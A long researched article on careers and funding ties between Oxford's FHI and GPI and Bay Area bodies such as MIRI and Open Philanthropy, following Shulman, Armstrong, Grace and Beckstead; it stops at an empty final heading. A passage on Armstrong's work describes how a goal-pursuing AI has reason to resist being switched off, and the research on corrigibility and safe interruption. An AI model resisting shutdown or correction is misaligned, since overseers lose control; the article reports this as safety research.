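# Careers between Oxford and the Bay Area in AI safety, and how much a few people connect the two

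## The institutions in Oxford and the Bay Area, and what counts as a link between them

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. For years very few people worked on it full time, and many of those who did were in Oxford or the San Francisco Bay Area. In Oxford, two university institutes came to the subject mainly through philosophy. In the Bay Area, a small research charity, a large grantmaker and later the AI companies took it up. Researchers have moved between the two places since about 2008, and some have held posts in both at once. Whether a few such people connect the two groups, or the groups would be in touch without them, depends on what the organisations were and what counts as a link.

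Staff numbers are small enough for individuals to matter. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the older of the two Oxford institutes, had three salaried researchers besides its director in its first years and about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. These figures come from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Anders Sandberg (2024), who worked there as a researcher from 2006 until it closed. He warns that his account is biased and incomplete.

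### FHI and GPI in Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Its first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a central subject only around 2011, while a chapter of Bostrom's planned book on extinction risks was growing into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. It added a team on AI governance (the rules and institutions that steer the technology) in 2017, which became its largest. In 2021 the governance team left the university and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. That year FHI moved to Trajan House, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to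 work out how to do the most good.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in the same faculty in 2018, with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its first director. It worked on similarly large questions in philosophy, economics and psychology, but in a more conventional academic form, with journal papers, workshops and a predoctoral programme for economists. The institute's *History of GPI* contains no headcount, but its list of publications marks about two dozen authors as staff at some point in the institute's seven years. This count excludes administrators and anyone who published nothing, and the two dozen did not all work there at once.

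### MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the laboratories

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older than either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. It took its present name in 2013 and has its office in Berkeley. For most of its life it did mathematical research on how to ensure that a machine more intelligent than its makers has goals that stay safe. It has relied on donations and has had a few dozen staff at most. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Bostrom often corresponded and that both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of technological optimists. The two founders came to know each other without any exchange of staff between their institutes. In 2006 FHI started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*. The forum LessWrong later grew out of it and became a main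 place of discussion for people in both cities.

Open Philanthropy, the San Francisco grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its staff grew past a hundred in the early 2020s. Sandberg calls it FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The second grant was about ten times what Martin's school at Oxford gave FHI in its first round of funding, from 2006 to 2012. Open Philanthropy also recommended two grants to GPI, totalling £2,395,000, towards operating costs, on top of its February 2023 support. These grants connected the two places more than any single researcher's travel could, although people at both ends had to propose and approve them.

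The AI laboratories were the last of these organisations to appear and are now the largest. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic there in 2021. Both companies build the systems whose dangers the other organisations study, and both have employed safety researchers from early on. Each now has thousands of employees, far more than FHI had at its peak. The best known of Berkeley's university research groups is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell set up in 2016. Ough writes that dozens of FHI alumni now work in leading laboratories, think tanks and government agencies, but he does not break the figure down, so we can't tell how many of them went to California.

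The Oxford circle means the people who worked for or held a formal title at FHI, GPI and the organisations that grew out of them or shared their offices. The Bay Area circle means the people with the same ties to MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley research groups, OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Why people left Oxford

FHI hired people on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to "maybe about 30%" of them. He defends the short contracts because, he says, the university made dismissal practically impossible, and FHI could not otherwise have taken a chance on someone unusual. As an illustration, if 30 of the 40 staff at FHI's peak were on first contracts of two and a half years, 12 contracts would end each year, and about eight of those people would need another job.

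Oxford still constrained FHI even when donors provided money. FHI had to fit new staff into the university's pay scale. Sandberg also found it nearly impossible to arrange senior posts for people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, which was a handicap because FHI wanted computer scientists. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account.

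According to the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) website, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Ough's magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* dates the freeze to late 2020, attributes it to the university, and adds that it was occasionally eased through negotiation. Much of the £13.3m grant remained unspent. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

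Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on the closure after doing so. The spokesperson also acknowledged FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field", which researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue. The university told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision was difficult. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university repeated its statement about research structures, and Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. The only concrete reason comes from Bostrom, who says the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Bostrom says he also asked about an offensive email he had written in 1996, over which the university had suspended him in 2023 before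 an investigation ended in his favour. He says the university told him the email had played no part in the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

Former insiders have made some of the university's case, which it never made in public. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once an administrator at FHI, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues did not put enough effort into university politics to keep a stable relationship with the faculty. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of that relationship. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and FHI staff told Ough that this was poorly received. Nearly all of this testimony, including the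 criticism, comes from people who worked at FHI, so the faculty's own view of the freeze remains largely unknown.

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI, and its published history gives no reason. Ough had pointed to GPI as a comparable institute that survived under the same faculty, and that was less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to recognise.

Leaving FHI is therefore weak evidence that someone was attracted to California. Someone who left in 2016 may have turned down an extension or may never have been offered one, and a CV rarely shows which. Departures after 2020 are even weaker evidence, because FHI was shrinking regardless of what its staff wanted. Short contracts and a freeze also don't explain where people went next. Several former FHI researchers joined Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit with no affiliation to the university, and never had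 to leave the city.

### What counts as a tie

A tie is a documented link between a person and an organisation. Careers in the two circles include five kinds of tie, which require very different things of the person.

- **Job.** This takes most of a person's working week and usually puts them in a room with colleagues. FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute from 2018, belongs here.
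- **Studentship.** FHI paid for doctoral students from nearly every division of the university, law and zoology included. A student might be around for years and still answer to a supervisor in another department.
- **Visit.** Summer fellows, interns and academic guests came for a limited stay. Contact could be intense, and then it stopped.
- **Board seat.** A board meets a few times a year but has authority over the organisation. Sandberg, for instance, sat on the board of ALLFED, a nonprofit that plans for feeding people after a global disaster.
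- **Associate title.** This is the hardest to judge, since it can cover a long collaboration or little more than a name on a web page. The FHI associate Milan Ćirković edited a book with Bostrom and wrote several papers with FHI staff, which is more than some employees did.

FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, so being listed there after that doesn't show that someone still held a post.

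The definition leaves out some contact. Russell gave the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in Oxford in September 2013, but a speech does not count as a tie. GPI's publication list includes papers that its staff wrote with Carl Shulman and Nick Beckstead, whom GPI marks as neither staff nor affiliates. Counting only ties will therefore understate how much the two circles talked.

A person with concurrent appointments has ties to organisations in both circles at once, and can carry a question from one to the other in the same week. A person who makes a serial move leaves a post in one circle for a post in the other. The move transfers their knowledge and contacts once, and the old contacts then last only if someone keeps them up. Two jobs can also look simultaneous on a CV when one is mostly dormant because the person is on leave from it. The economist Eva Vivalt, in *Current plans as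 the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, explained that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to run GPI and would return in the autumn to teach. Toronto is outside both circles, but the same arrangement could occur between them.

Google DeepMind, one of the largest employers of AI safety researchers, has its headquarters in London, about an hour by train from Oxford. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, when the company was new. A researcher who moves from FHI to DeepMind joins an American-owned AI laboratory but not the Bay Area circle, so counting such moves as transatlantic would overstate the movement between the two places. Associate titles cause a different problem, because they don't show where a person works. Robin Hanson, the economist who turned *Overcoming Bias* into his personal blog, was an FHI research associate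 while he was a professor at George Mason University in Virginia. His title connects him to the Oxford circle but doesn't show how often he was in Oxford.

### Weak ties, structural holes and brokers

The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in "The Strength of Weak Ties" (1973) that weak ties do more than strong ones to connect two social circles. He measured the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, its emotional intensity, the confidences they share and the favours they exchange. Two people who are both close to a third tend to meet each other, so close friends end up in one cluster and hear the same news. A link to a different cluster is therefore usually weak. Granovetter interviewed professional and managerial workers near Boston who had recently found jobs through a contact. Only about one in six had been seeing that contact often, and more than a quarter saw them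 once a year or less.

By this argument, a researcher who leaves Oxford for Berkeley may still be useful to Oxford as an acquaintance, long after friendships there have faded. A modest associate title can also matter more to contact between the circles than a full-time job. Granovetter wrote about ties between people, though, and a post at an organisation is only indirect evidence of whom its holder talked to.

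In *Structural Holes* (1992), Ronald Burt shifted attention from ties to the gaps they cross. He called a gap between two groups that have little contact with each other a structural hole. A broker is someone who connects the two groups. Suppose that twenty people in Oxford know each other, as do twenty in Berkeley, but only one woman in Oxford knows both groups. She hears of a vacancy in Berkeley before anyone else in Oxford does, and she can choose whom to tell. Burt saw both the early information and the choice as advantages.

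Her advantage lasts only while the two groups are otherwise poorly connected. If ten other people also know both groups, or if everybody reads the same forum and applies to the same funder, news travels between the groups without her. Someone who has held many jobs on both sides of the Atlantic is therefore not necessarily a broker, because that also depends on what other routes existed at the time. Network researchers measure this with betweenness centrality, which is how often a person lies on the shortest path between others, and with removal tests, which check whether the groups stay connected when a person or organisation is deleted from the network.

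## Carl Shulman, Katja Grace and the people attached to both FHI and MIRI

FHI and MIRI were in contact before anyone is known to have held a post at both. In 2008 Yudkowsky spoke at an FHI conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg lists AI as only one of several topics there. FHI also held a workshop on existential risk that year, where participants estimated the likelihood of various disasters in a survey. Ough credits an FHI workshop of this period with bringing together thinkers who had previously worked apart, including Yudkowsky.

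In December 2012 the two organisations met in Oxford again, this time mainly to discuss AI. The city hosted a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities), and FHI followed it with its own conference, AGI Impacts. The Singularity Institute, which became MIRI the next year, had offered $1,000 for the best paper from these events on how to design such machines safely. According to the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, the prize went to Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist at the University of Wisconsin. The newsletter also describes Carl Shulman as an "SI researcher" and links to the abstract of his talk, on whether people could use untrustworthy brain emulations (software copies of brains) to make trustworthy ones. FHI had helped to define this technology by publishing a roadmap for building a brain emulation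 in 2008.

After the conference, FHI and MIRI staff had breakfast together and discussed future plans, according to a photo caption in Sandberg's history. The caption doesn't give an agenda, a list of people or an outcome. Both organisations had plans to discuss. The Singularity Institute had just sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and handed its rationality training to a separate charity. It wanted to spend much more of its money on research and was trying to raise up to $230,000. FHI had recently taken on Stuart Armstrong, Daniel Dewey and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. The photograph is good evidence that the two staffs knew each other, but not that they agreed on anything.

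### Carl Shulman's posts and papers

Shulman is prominent, but his career is hard to date. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists two 2009 papers on machine ethics that he wrote with Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton. In *Carl Shulman*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), Fabiano and ignoranceprior give his title at MIRI as research fellow and mention an earlier job at Clarium Capital, an investment firm.

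The earliest firm date for Shulman's FHI title is August 2016. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman, August 19, 2016*, a set of notes on which kinds of beings deserve moral concern, lists him as an FHI research associate. Shulman was then affiliated with Oxford and his interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, with San Francisco, but they already knew each other from the Singularity Institute, a Berkeley charity that Muehlhauser had run in 2012 when Shulman was a researcher there.

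By March 2018 Shulman was also an adviser to Open Philanthropy. More than five years later, *I'm interviewing Carl Shulman — what should I ask him?* (Wiblin, 2023) still introduced him as an adviser there.

Shulman was therefore at the Singularity Institute in December 2012 and at FHI by August 2016. There is no date for when he left the first or joined the second, so he may have held both posts at once. Dated evidence supports only a later overlap, between his posts at FHI and Open Philanthropy.

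His papers with Bostrom are better evidence of what his FHI title meant. In 2009 Shulman had written an explanatory entry on selecting embryos over several generations for the website The Uncertain Future. Five years later he and Bostrom published a paper on embryo selection as a way to raise intelligence. He then worked with Armstrong and Bostrom on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model of competing AI projects. Each project can go faster by doing less safety work. If the winner takes everything, a careful project that finishes second gets nothing, so every project has a reason to take risks it would not take without competitors. Sandberg treats the paper as an early part of FHI's work on AI governance.

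From 2021 Shulman and Bostrom wrote about digital minds, meaning AI systems or emulated brains whose interests might matter morally. One problem they raised is that some of these minds might be "super-beneficiaries", able to get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. An ethics that maximises total wellbeing would then seem to favour giving them nearly everything. Their 2022 paper dealt with the security, persuasion and political problems of a society of humans and digital minds. The collaboration had by then lasted at least eight years and covered genetics, arms races and moral philosophy, so Shulman's affiliation was more than a courtesy listing on a web page.

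Shulman had no title at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) when he worked with Elliott Thornley, a philosopher there, on a paper about how much governments should spend to prevent catastrophes. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a GPI research agenda, cites their then forthcoming paper for the claim that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might justify a focus on AI. GPI was best known for longtermism, the view that the wellbeing of people in the far future matters as much as that of people alive now. The paper gave the institute a case for AI research that readers could accept without being longtermists.

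### The money Shulman could direct

Shulman's second role gave him influence over grants. In March 2018 Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to the American arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism for a new fund that Shulman would run. The announcement, *Centre for Effective Altruism — New Discretionary Fund*, discloses that he was both an FHI research associate and an Open Philanthropy adviser.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that a large funder makes its best grants first, so its last $5 million goes to weaker projects. Shulman would be starting with his own best ideas. He only had to do better with his first $5 million than Open Philanthropy did with its last, not be a better grantmaker overall. Because he had already advised Open Philanthropy extensively, it expected him to find grants that its own staff could not.

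Shulman also took part in a separate programme for outside investigators, in which Open Philanthropy's decision-makers discussed each recommendation in detail before it paid anything. The fund allowed him to act without that discussion. He was considering, among other things, studies of when transformative AI might arrive and better models for predicting which biotechnology research would succeed.

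The early uses of the fund were more modest. Someone asked about them on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What grants has Carl Shulman's discretionary fund made?*, and learned that it had supported a donor lottery and made grants to ALLFED, a food-security nonprofit, and Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. In a donor lottery, people pay into a pot and one winner decides where all of it goes. The fund made up the rest of each pot and expected to break even on average, though it could lose or gain a million dollars on a single draw. Sandberg sat on ALLFED's board, so money from San Francisco reached an organisation with an FHI connection through Shulman, an FHI associate. There is no evidence that Shulman advised on Open Philanthropy's much larger grants to FHI.

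### Stuart Armstrong's work for MIRI from Oxford

Armstrong did as much with MIRI as many people who moved to Berkeley, and he kept his Oxford job throughout. Sandberg dates Armstrong's hiring to 2011, but FHI had published a technical report by Armstrong on utility indifference in 2010, so he already had some connection with the institute. An AI that is pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Armstrong proposed adjusting what the system values so that it expects to do equally well whether or not it is switched off, and so has no reason to resist the switch or to press it.

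MIRI built on this idea in *Corrigibility* (2015), where Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky asked how to make a system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. Both institutes can fairly claim the paper. FHI lists it among its own publications, while MIRI calls it "MIRI's paper" and notes that utility indifference plays a role in it.

MIRI also paid for some of Armstrong's work. It contracted him to write *Smarter Than Us* (2014), a short popular book on the problem of controlling a superintelligent machine. It later sponsored a solitary retreat for him to think of new ways to control AI. He came back with 16 ideas "of varying usefulness and polish", wrote each one up and drew a diagram of which ideas depended on which. MIRI called him an "Oxford researcher" in its account of the retreat, so it evidently regarded him as employed elsewhere.

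Descriptions of Armstrong's affiliation were less consistent in June 2016. He and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind had written a paper on how to interrupt a learning system repeatedly without teaching it to expect or avoid the interruptions. In its newsletter, MIRI (2016) described Armstrong as belonging to "FHI and MIRI". The same month, the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) gave only his Oxford post, the Alexander Tamas Fellowship at FHI. So did *Asilomar bios* (2017), which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, prepared for an AI conference in January 2017. Armstrong had ties to MIRI through a book contract, a sponsored retreat and a joint paper, but the newsletter's phrase is the only evidence that he held a formal position there.

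Stuart Armstrong later left FHI for Aligned AI, according to his Foresight Institute profile. Neither that profile nor his page on the OECD's AI site lists a job with any organisation in the Bay Area circle.

### Katja Grace and the origin of AI Impacts

The Lifeboat Foundation's undated profile *Katja Grace* describes her as a student at the Australian National University and a past visiting fellow at both FHI and the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. It also describes work of hers that fits FHI closely, on the Great Filter, an argument by the FHI associate Robin Hanson. He argues that because the universe looks empty, something must make it very rare for dead matter to develop into a civilisation that spreads between the stars. Humanity may have passed this obstacle already, or it may still be ahead. Grace compared several rules for reasoning from the fact that one exists,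 and found that they basically agree, since each makes the obstacles still ahead look larger than people would otherwise think.

Her next known work was for MIRI, which in 2013 published her technical report on how fast algorithms had improved in six fields. She then co-founded AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on when human-level AI might arrive and what it would do. AI Impacts says it is based at MIRI, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Katja Grace* describes her as a MIRI researcher and AI Impacts as "her project". So Grace was attached to a Berkeley organisation during these years, and her documented tie to FHI was the earlier visit.

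Ough tells the story differently. He places the beginning of "the project that became AI Impacts" at FHI and credits Grace "with Evans and others", meaning Owain Evans, then an FHI researcher. The dates make this hard to accept. AI Impacts was publishing Grace's posts by May 2015, and in March 2016 she wrote there that "we're making a survey" and asked readers for help. That survey is the work she is known to have done with Evans, and it came after AI Impacts was founded. The project's long list of past contributors includes John Salvatier, another author of the survey, but not Evans. Most likely, Ough or someone he interviewed confused the survey with the project that organised it. Conversations at FHI may still have given Grace the idea for AI Impacts, since she had visited before the project existed.

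AI Impacts did draw on both institutes. Around 2012 Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute in Berkeley, searched the literature for predictions about AI and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong, in Oxford, analysed the predictions with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. They reported that people in every decade tended to expect human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, and that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Armstrong presented the results at the Singularity Summit that year. In May 2015 Grace thanked MIRI for the same collection, put it on the AI Impacts site and used it to ask why AGI researchers expected success so soon. A year later AI Impacts, also in Berkeley, published a post about an error it had found in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. The Singularity Institute newsletter now carries a note that the findings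 rest on an error in the dataset. The connection between Oxford and Berkeley let people correct each other's work, which made it more valuable than if it had only provided introductions.

FHI contributed both experience and staff to the survey. Sandberg and Bostrom had polled conference participants about machine intelligence in 2011, and Bostrom later ran a larger survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller. Grace led the next one, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Her co-authors were Salvatier, Evans, the political scientist Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who came to FHI that year to start its governance programme. In Sandberg's summary, AI researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave a "non-trivial" probability to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. On her site, *Katja Grace*, Grace says she co-wrote one of the most discussed scientific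 papers of 2017. She doesn't name it, but it is almost certainly this one. Sandberg includes the survey in his account of FHI's research although Grace was based in Berkeley, so someone who read only his history would probably be wrong about who employed her.

### What an associate title shows

The Singularity Institute's associates did not get enough support to work full time, and the programme added research "with almost no increase in our funding levels", according to the institute's LessWrong post *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*. An early strategic plan from MIRI likewise separates recruiting associates from hiring researchers. An organisation can easily hand out a title that costs it almost nothing, so the title alone is poor evidence that anyone was doing much.

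The four associates whom the Singularity Institute announced in December 2012 were nevertheless active. Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz had just spent a week in Berkeley working on a mathematical problem with Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Barasz worked at Google and had also put up part of the money for that winter's fundraising drive. Hibbard had won the prize in Oxford. Benja Fallenstein was a mathematics student in Vienna and went on to co-write *Corrigibility*. At least three of the four received the title in recognition of work they had already done. But these four were singled out in a newsletter, so they may not be typical of the associates.

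The same bias affects what we know about FHI's associates. Sandberg mentions Peter Taylor, who started a network to bring scientific advice on risk to insurers, and Peter Eckersley, who started the AI Objectives Institute with him. Sandberg would have had nothing to write about associates who did nothing, so we can't tell from his history how common people like Taylor and Eckersley were.

Shulman's papers clearly show that he collaborated regularly with Bostrom, whatever his title involved. They don't show where he lived or how often he was in the FHI office. Grace's two visiting fellowships are weaker evidence, because the profile that lists them doesn't give dates or describe what she did there. Only the survey shows that her connection with FHI lasted.

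Other websites besides FHI's also had out-of-date listings. Fabiano and ignoranceprior still list Shulman as a current MIRI research fellow, years after other sources began identifying him by his affiliations with FHI and Open Philanthropy. The Foresight Institute lists Armstrong under Aligned AI, but in the biography below he describes his research at FHI in the present tense. A reader who trusted both pages would count two concurrent appointments that may never have existed.

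## Nick Beckstead and the FHI and MIRI staff who joined Open Philanthropy

Nick Beckstead left FHI in 2014 for a job at Open Philanthropy. About three years later, he was investigating whether Open Philanthropy should fund FHI. He held the two positions one after the other, unlike Shulman, who kept his FHI title while advising Open Philanthropy. Beckstead's new job also gave him a say over far more money than Shulman's fund had.

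### From Rutgers to FHI and Open Philanthropy

Beckstead was connected with Oxford before he worked there. As a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers University, he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Nick Beckstead*. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and it was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. He finished his doctorate in 2013 and then became a research fellow at FHI. He writes in *About Me* (2025), on his own site, that he joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 as an early employee.

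He did some work at FHI that reached people outside philosophy. With Toby Ord, another philosopher at the institute, he wrote a chapter on existential risk for the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. (An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.)

Beckstead took some of Oxford's ideas with him. In August 2014 he published notes of a conversation with Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, about whether effective altruists should take a "long-run" perspective. A year later he wrote a post on differential technological development for the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. Bostrom had proposed this idea, which is to speed up technologies that protect people and slow down those that endanger them, in the early 2000s. Beckstead called his post "some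 early thinking", so he was introducing the idea to GiveWell's readers, not announcing a policy.

### The argument of his dissertation

Beckstead's dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that what matters most about our actions now is how they affect the course of civilisation over millions or billions of years. Humanity could last a very long time, so future people may greatly outnumber those alive today. If their lives matter as much as ours, even a small chance of improving the whole future can outweigh a certain benefit to people now. By this reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of saving a future in which ten trillion people would live is worth as much as saving ten million lives for certain.

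The argument has two obvious weak points. It may be impossible to predict how anything done today will affect the distant future. And some philosophers deny that adding happy people makes the world better, in which case preventing extinction matters much less than the argument implies. According to the EA Forum's entry, people often credit the dissertation as an important early contribution to longtermism. Beckstead published a shorter version of the argument in 2019, in an Oxford University Press book co-edited by GPI's director, Hilary Greaves. He was working for Open Philanthropy by then, but was still contributing to Oxford philosophy five years after leaving Oxford.

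### The Future Fund and what came after

By 2020 Beckstead oversaw a substantial part of Open Philanthropy's research and grantmaking on global catastrophic risks, according to the event listing *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020* (2020). He had also led the creation of its programmes in scientific research and effective altruism.

In November 2021 Beckstead became chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange, and he ran its Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, was then one of the richest people in the industry. The fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*.

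The exchange collapsed in November 2022. The whole Future Fund team resigned on Thursday 10 November, the date implied by Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Five people signed the statement, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*: Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and that they doubted the "legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had supplied the money. They expected the fund to break many of its commitments to grantees, and could offer only to answer grantees' emails in a personal capacity.

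Beckstead was next policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. His own account, which lists his jobs in reverse chronological order, places this job and some consulting after the Future Fund, though some summaries of his career put the job before it. In June 2023, the EA Forum's entry on him still described him as a consultant and did not mention the Center, which fits his account. No exact dates are available for the job. By February 2025 he had founded the Secure AI Project, where he is chief executive. It develops and advocates for policies to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI.

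None of these later employers belongs to either circle as defined here, so Beckstead's last job in the Bay Area circle ended in 2021. He kept a tie to Oxford for longer. He was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism by August 2017, and the EA Forum carried the news in September 2023 that he was leaving the boards of Effective Ventures, as the charity's legal body was by then called. For several years he therefore had both a job in San Francisco and a board seat in Oxford, which a list of his jobs alone would not show.

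### Whether the dissertation shaped the grants

The dissertation's influence is easiest to see in the Future Fund. The fund's stated purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and the EA Forum's *Future Fund* describes its scope in similar terms. Beckstead ran the fund and could act on his own view of what mattered. But Bankman-Fried provided the money and may have hired Beckstead because the two already agreed, so the match between the thesis and the fund's purpose doesn't show whether either persuaded the other.

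Beckstead's portfolio at Open Philanthropy was more mixed and included scientific research as well as catastrophic risks. In July 2017 he investigated a $150,000 grant to a group that wanted to improve how science is organised. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Research — Exit Grant* says this followed an earlier grant of $300,000. Someone who cared only about the far future would be unlikely to start with such a group, although better science might help in the long run too.

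His reasoning about the Centre for Effective Altruism that summer was also more practical than in the dissertation. He investigated a $2.5 million grant to the charity, and the write-up by Open Philanthropy (2017) relies mostly on ordinary cost-effectiveness. The charity had spent less than $5 million in its history. Its members had pledged about $1.4 billion, of which Open Philanthropy expected at least $150 million to reach effective charities that would not otherwise have received it. Beckstead also published forecasts that readers could check later, such as a 71% probability that Giving What We Can would have between 3,500 and 5,000 members at the start of 2018.

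The write-ups for FHI contain no arithmetic about trillions of future people either. They start from the premise that existential risk is worth funding and discuss whether FHI would use the money well. The dissertation may have influenced which fields Beckstead looked at, but he asked much the same questions about an organisation as any other careful funder would.

### The two grants to FHI

Beckstead investigated both of Open Philanthropy's large grants to FHI. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended £1,620,452 in general support (*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017). FHI was then spending about £1 million a year, most of it from academic grants that were hard to predict. It planned to add £1 million of the new money to its reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. With a year's expenses in reserve, FHI could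 offer jobs without waiting to hear about grant applications.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) describes a payment of £88,922 that allowed FHI to make one more hire, Piers Millett, a specialist in biological weapons control. Open Philanthropy treated the payment as part of the larger grant but made it separately for logistical reasons.

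Beckstead's case for the grant relied heavily on Bostrom, whom he considered a particularly original thinker. He judged *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far, and he hoped the money would help Bostrom produce more. He also thought FHI's researchers were philosophically sophisticated and had broad interests, and he liked that their values were close to those of effective altruism. He saw FHI's technical work with Google DeepMind as another point in its favour.

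The reservations in the same write-up are more revealing. Junior researchers at FHI worked without much attention from a senior scientist. Bostrom was responsible for a large share of FHI's best work, but his position was already funded and he gave junior staff little guidance. More money might therefore buy much less than a proportional increase in good research. FHI also had little experience of policy work and limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology. A former junior researcher at FHI would be well placed to know about the lack of senior attention and about Bostrom's role.

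In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a series of awards worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. That averages about £4.5 million a year, more than four times FHI's annual spending when Beckstead wrote up the first grant. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* names him as the investigator. The largest portions went to the programme for young researchers that Owen Cotton-Barratt ran, to biosecurity and to AI governance. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives a slightly lower total and describes it as the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The school also reported that the money would fully fund up to eight graduate students, and quoted Beckstead on Open Philanthropy's behalf.

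Open Philanthropy firmly committed only £6 million at the start. The rest depended on FHI finding people to hire, and in 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring. By January 2021, when Open Philanthropy last revised its figures, it had committed $12,250,810, or between £9 million and £10 million at the exchange rates of those years. The hiring condition sensibly kept Open Philanthropy from paying for empty posts, but it also made the remaining money depend on FHI's relations with its faculty.

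FHI's relations with the university did it more damage than its limited expertise in machine learning, but the 2017 write-up doesn't list them among its reservations. Beckstead may not have foreseen the trouble, since the freeze was still three years away. He may also have known of some friction and left it out, because FHI's staff reviewed the write-up before publication and the university could read it afterwards. Either way, although a former FHI researcher investigated the grant, the write-up contained no warning about the problem that later stopped FHI from spending the money.

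Two later grants went through a different process. In February 2020, Open Philanthropy funded new doctoral places at FHI. Its Committee for Effective Altruism Support investigated that grant, according to *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. The same committee handled a grant for the young researchers' programme in May, and Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the members' individual judgments.

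| Date | Purpose | Amount | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | General support | £1,620,452 | Nick Beckstead |
| July 2018 | Young researchers' programme, biosecurity, AI governance | up to £13,428,434 | Nick Beckstead |
| February 2020 | Doctoral places | $939,263 | Committee |
| May 2020 | Young researchers' programme | £1,298,023 | Committee |

Open Philanthropy granted a further $3,121,861 to FHI's programme for early-career researchers in 2021, according to its own list. Money thus kept going from San Francisco to Oxford after one former FHI researcher was no longer the sole investigator.

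### What Open Philanthropy disclosed

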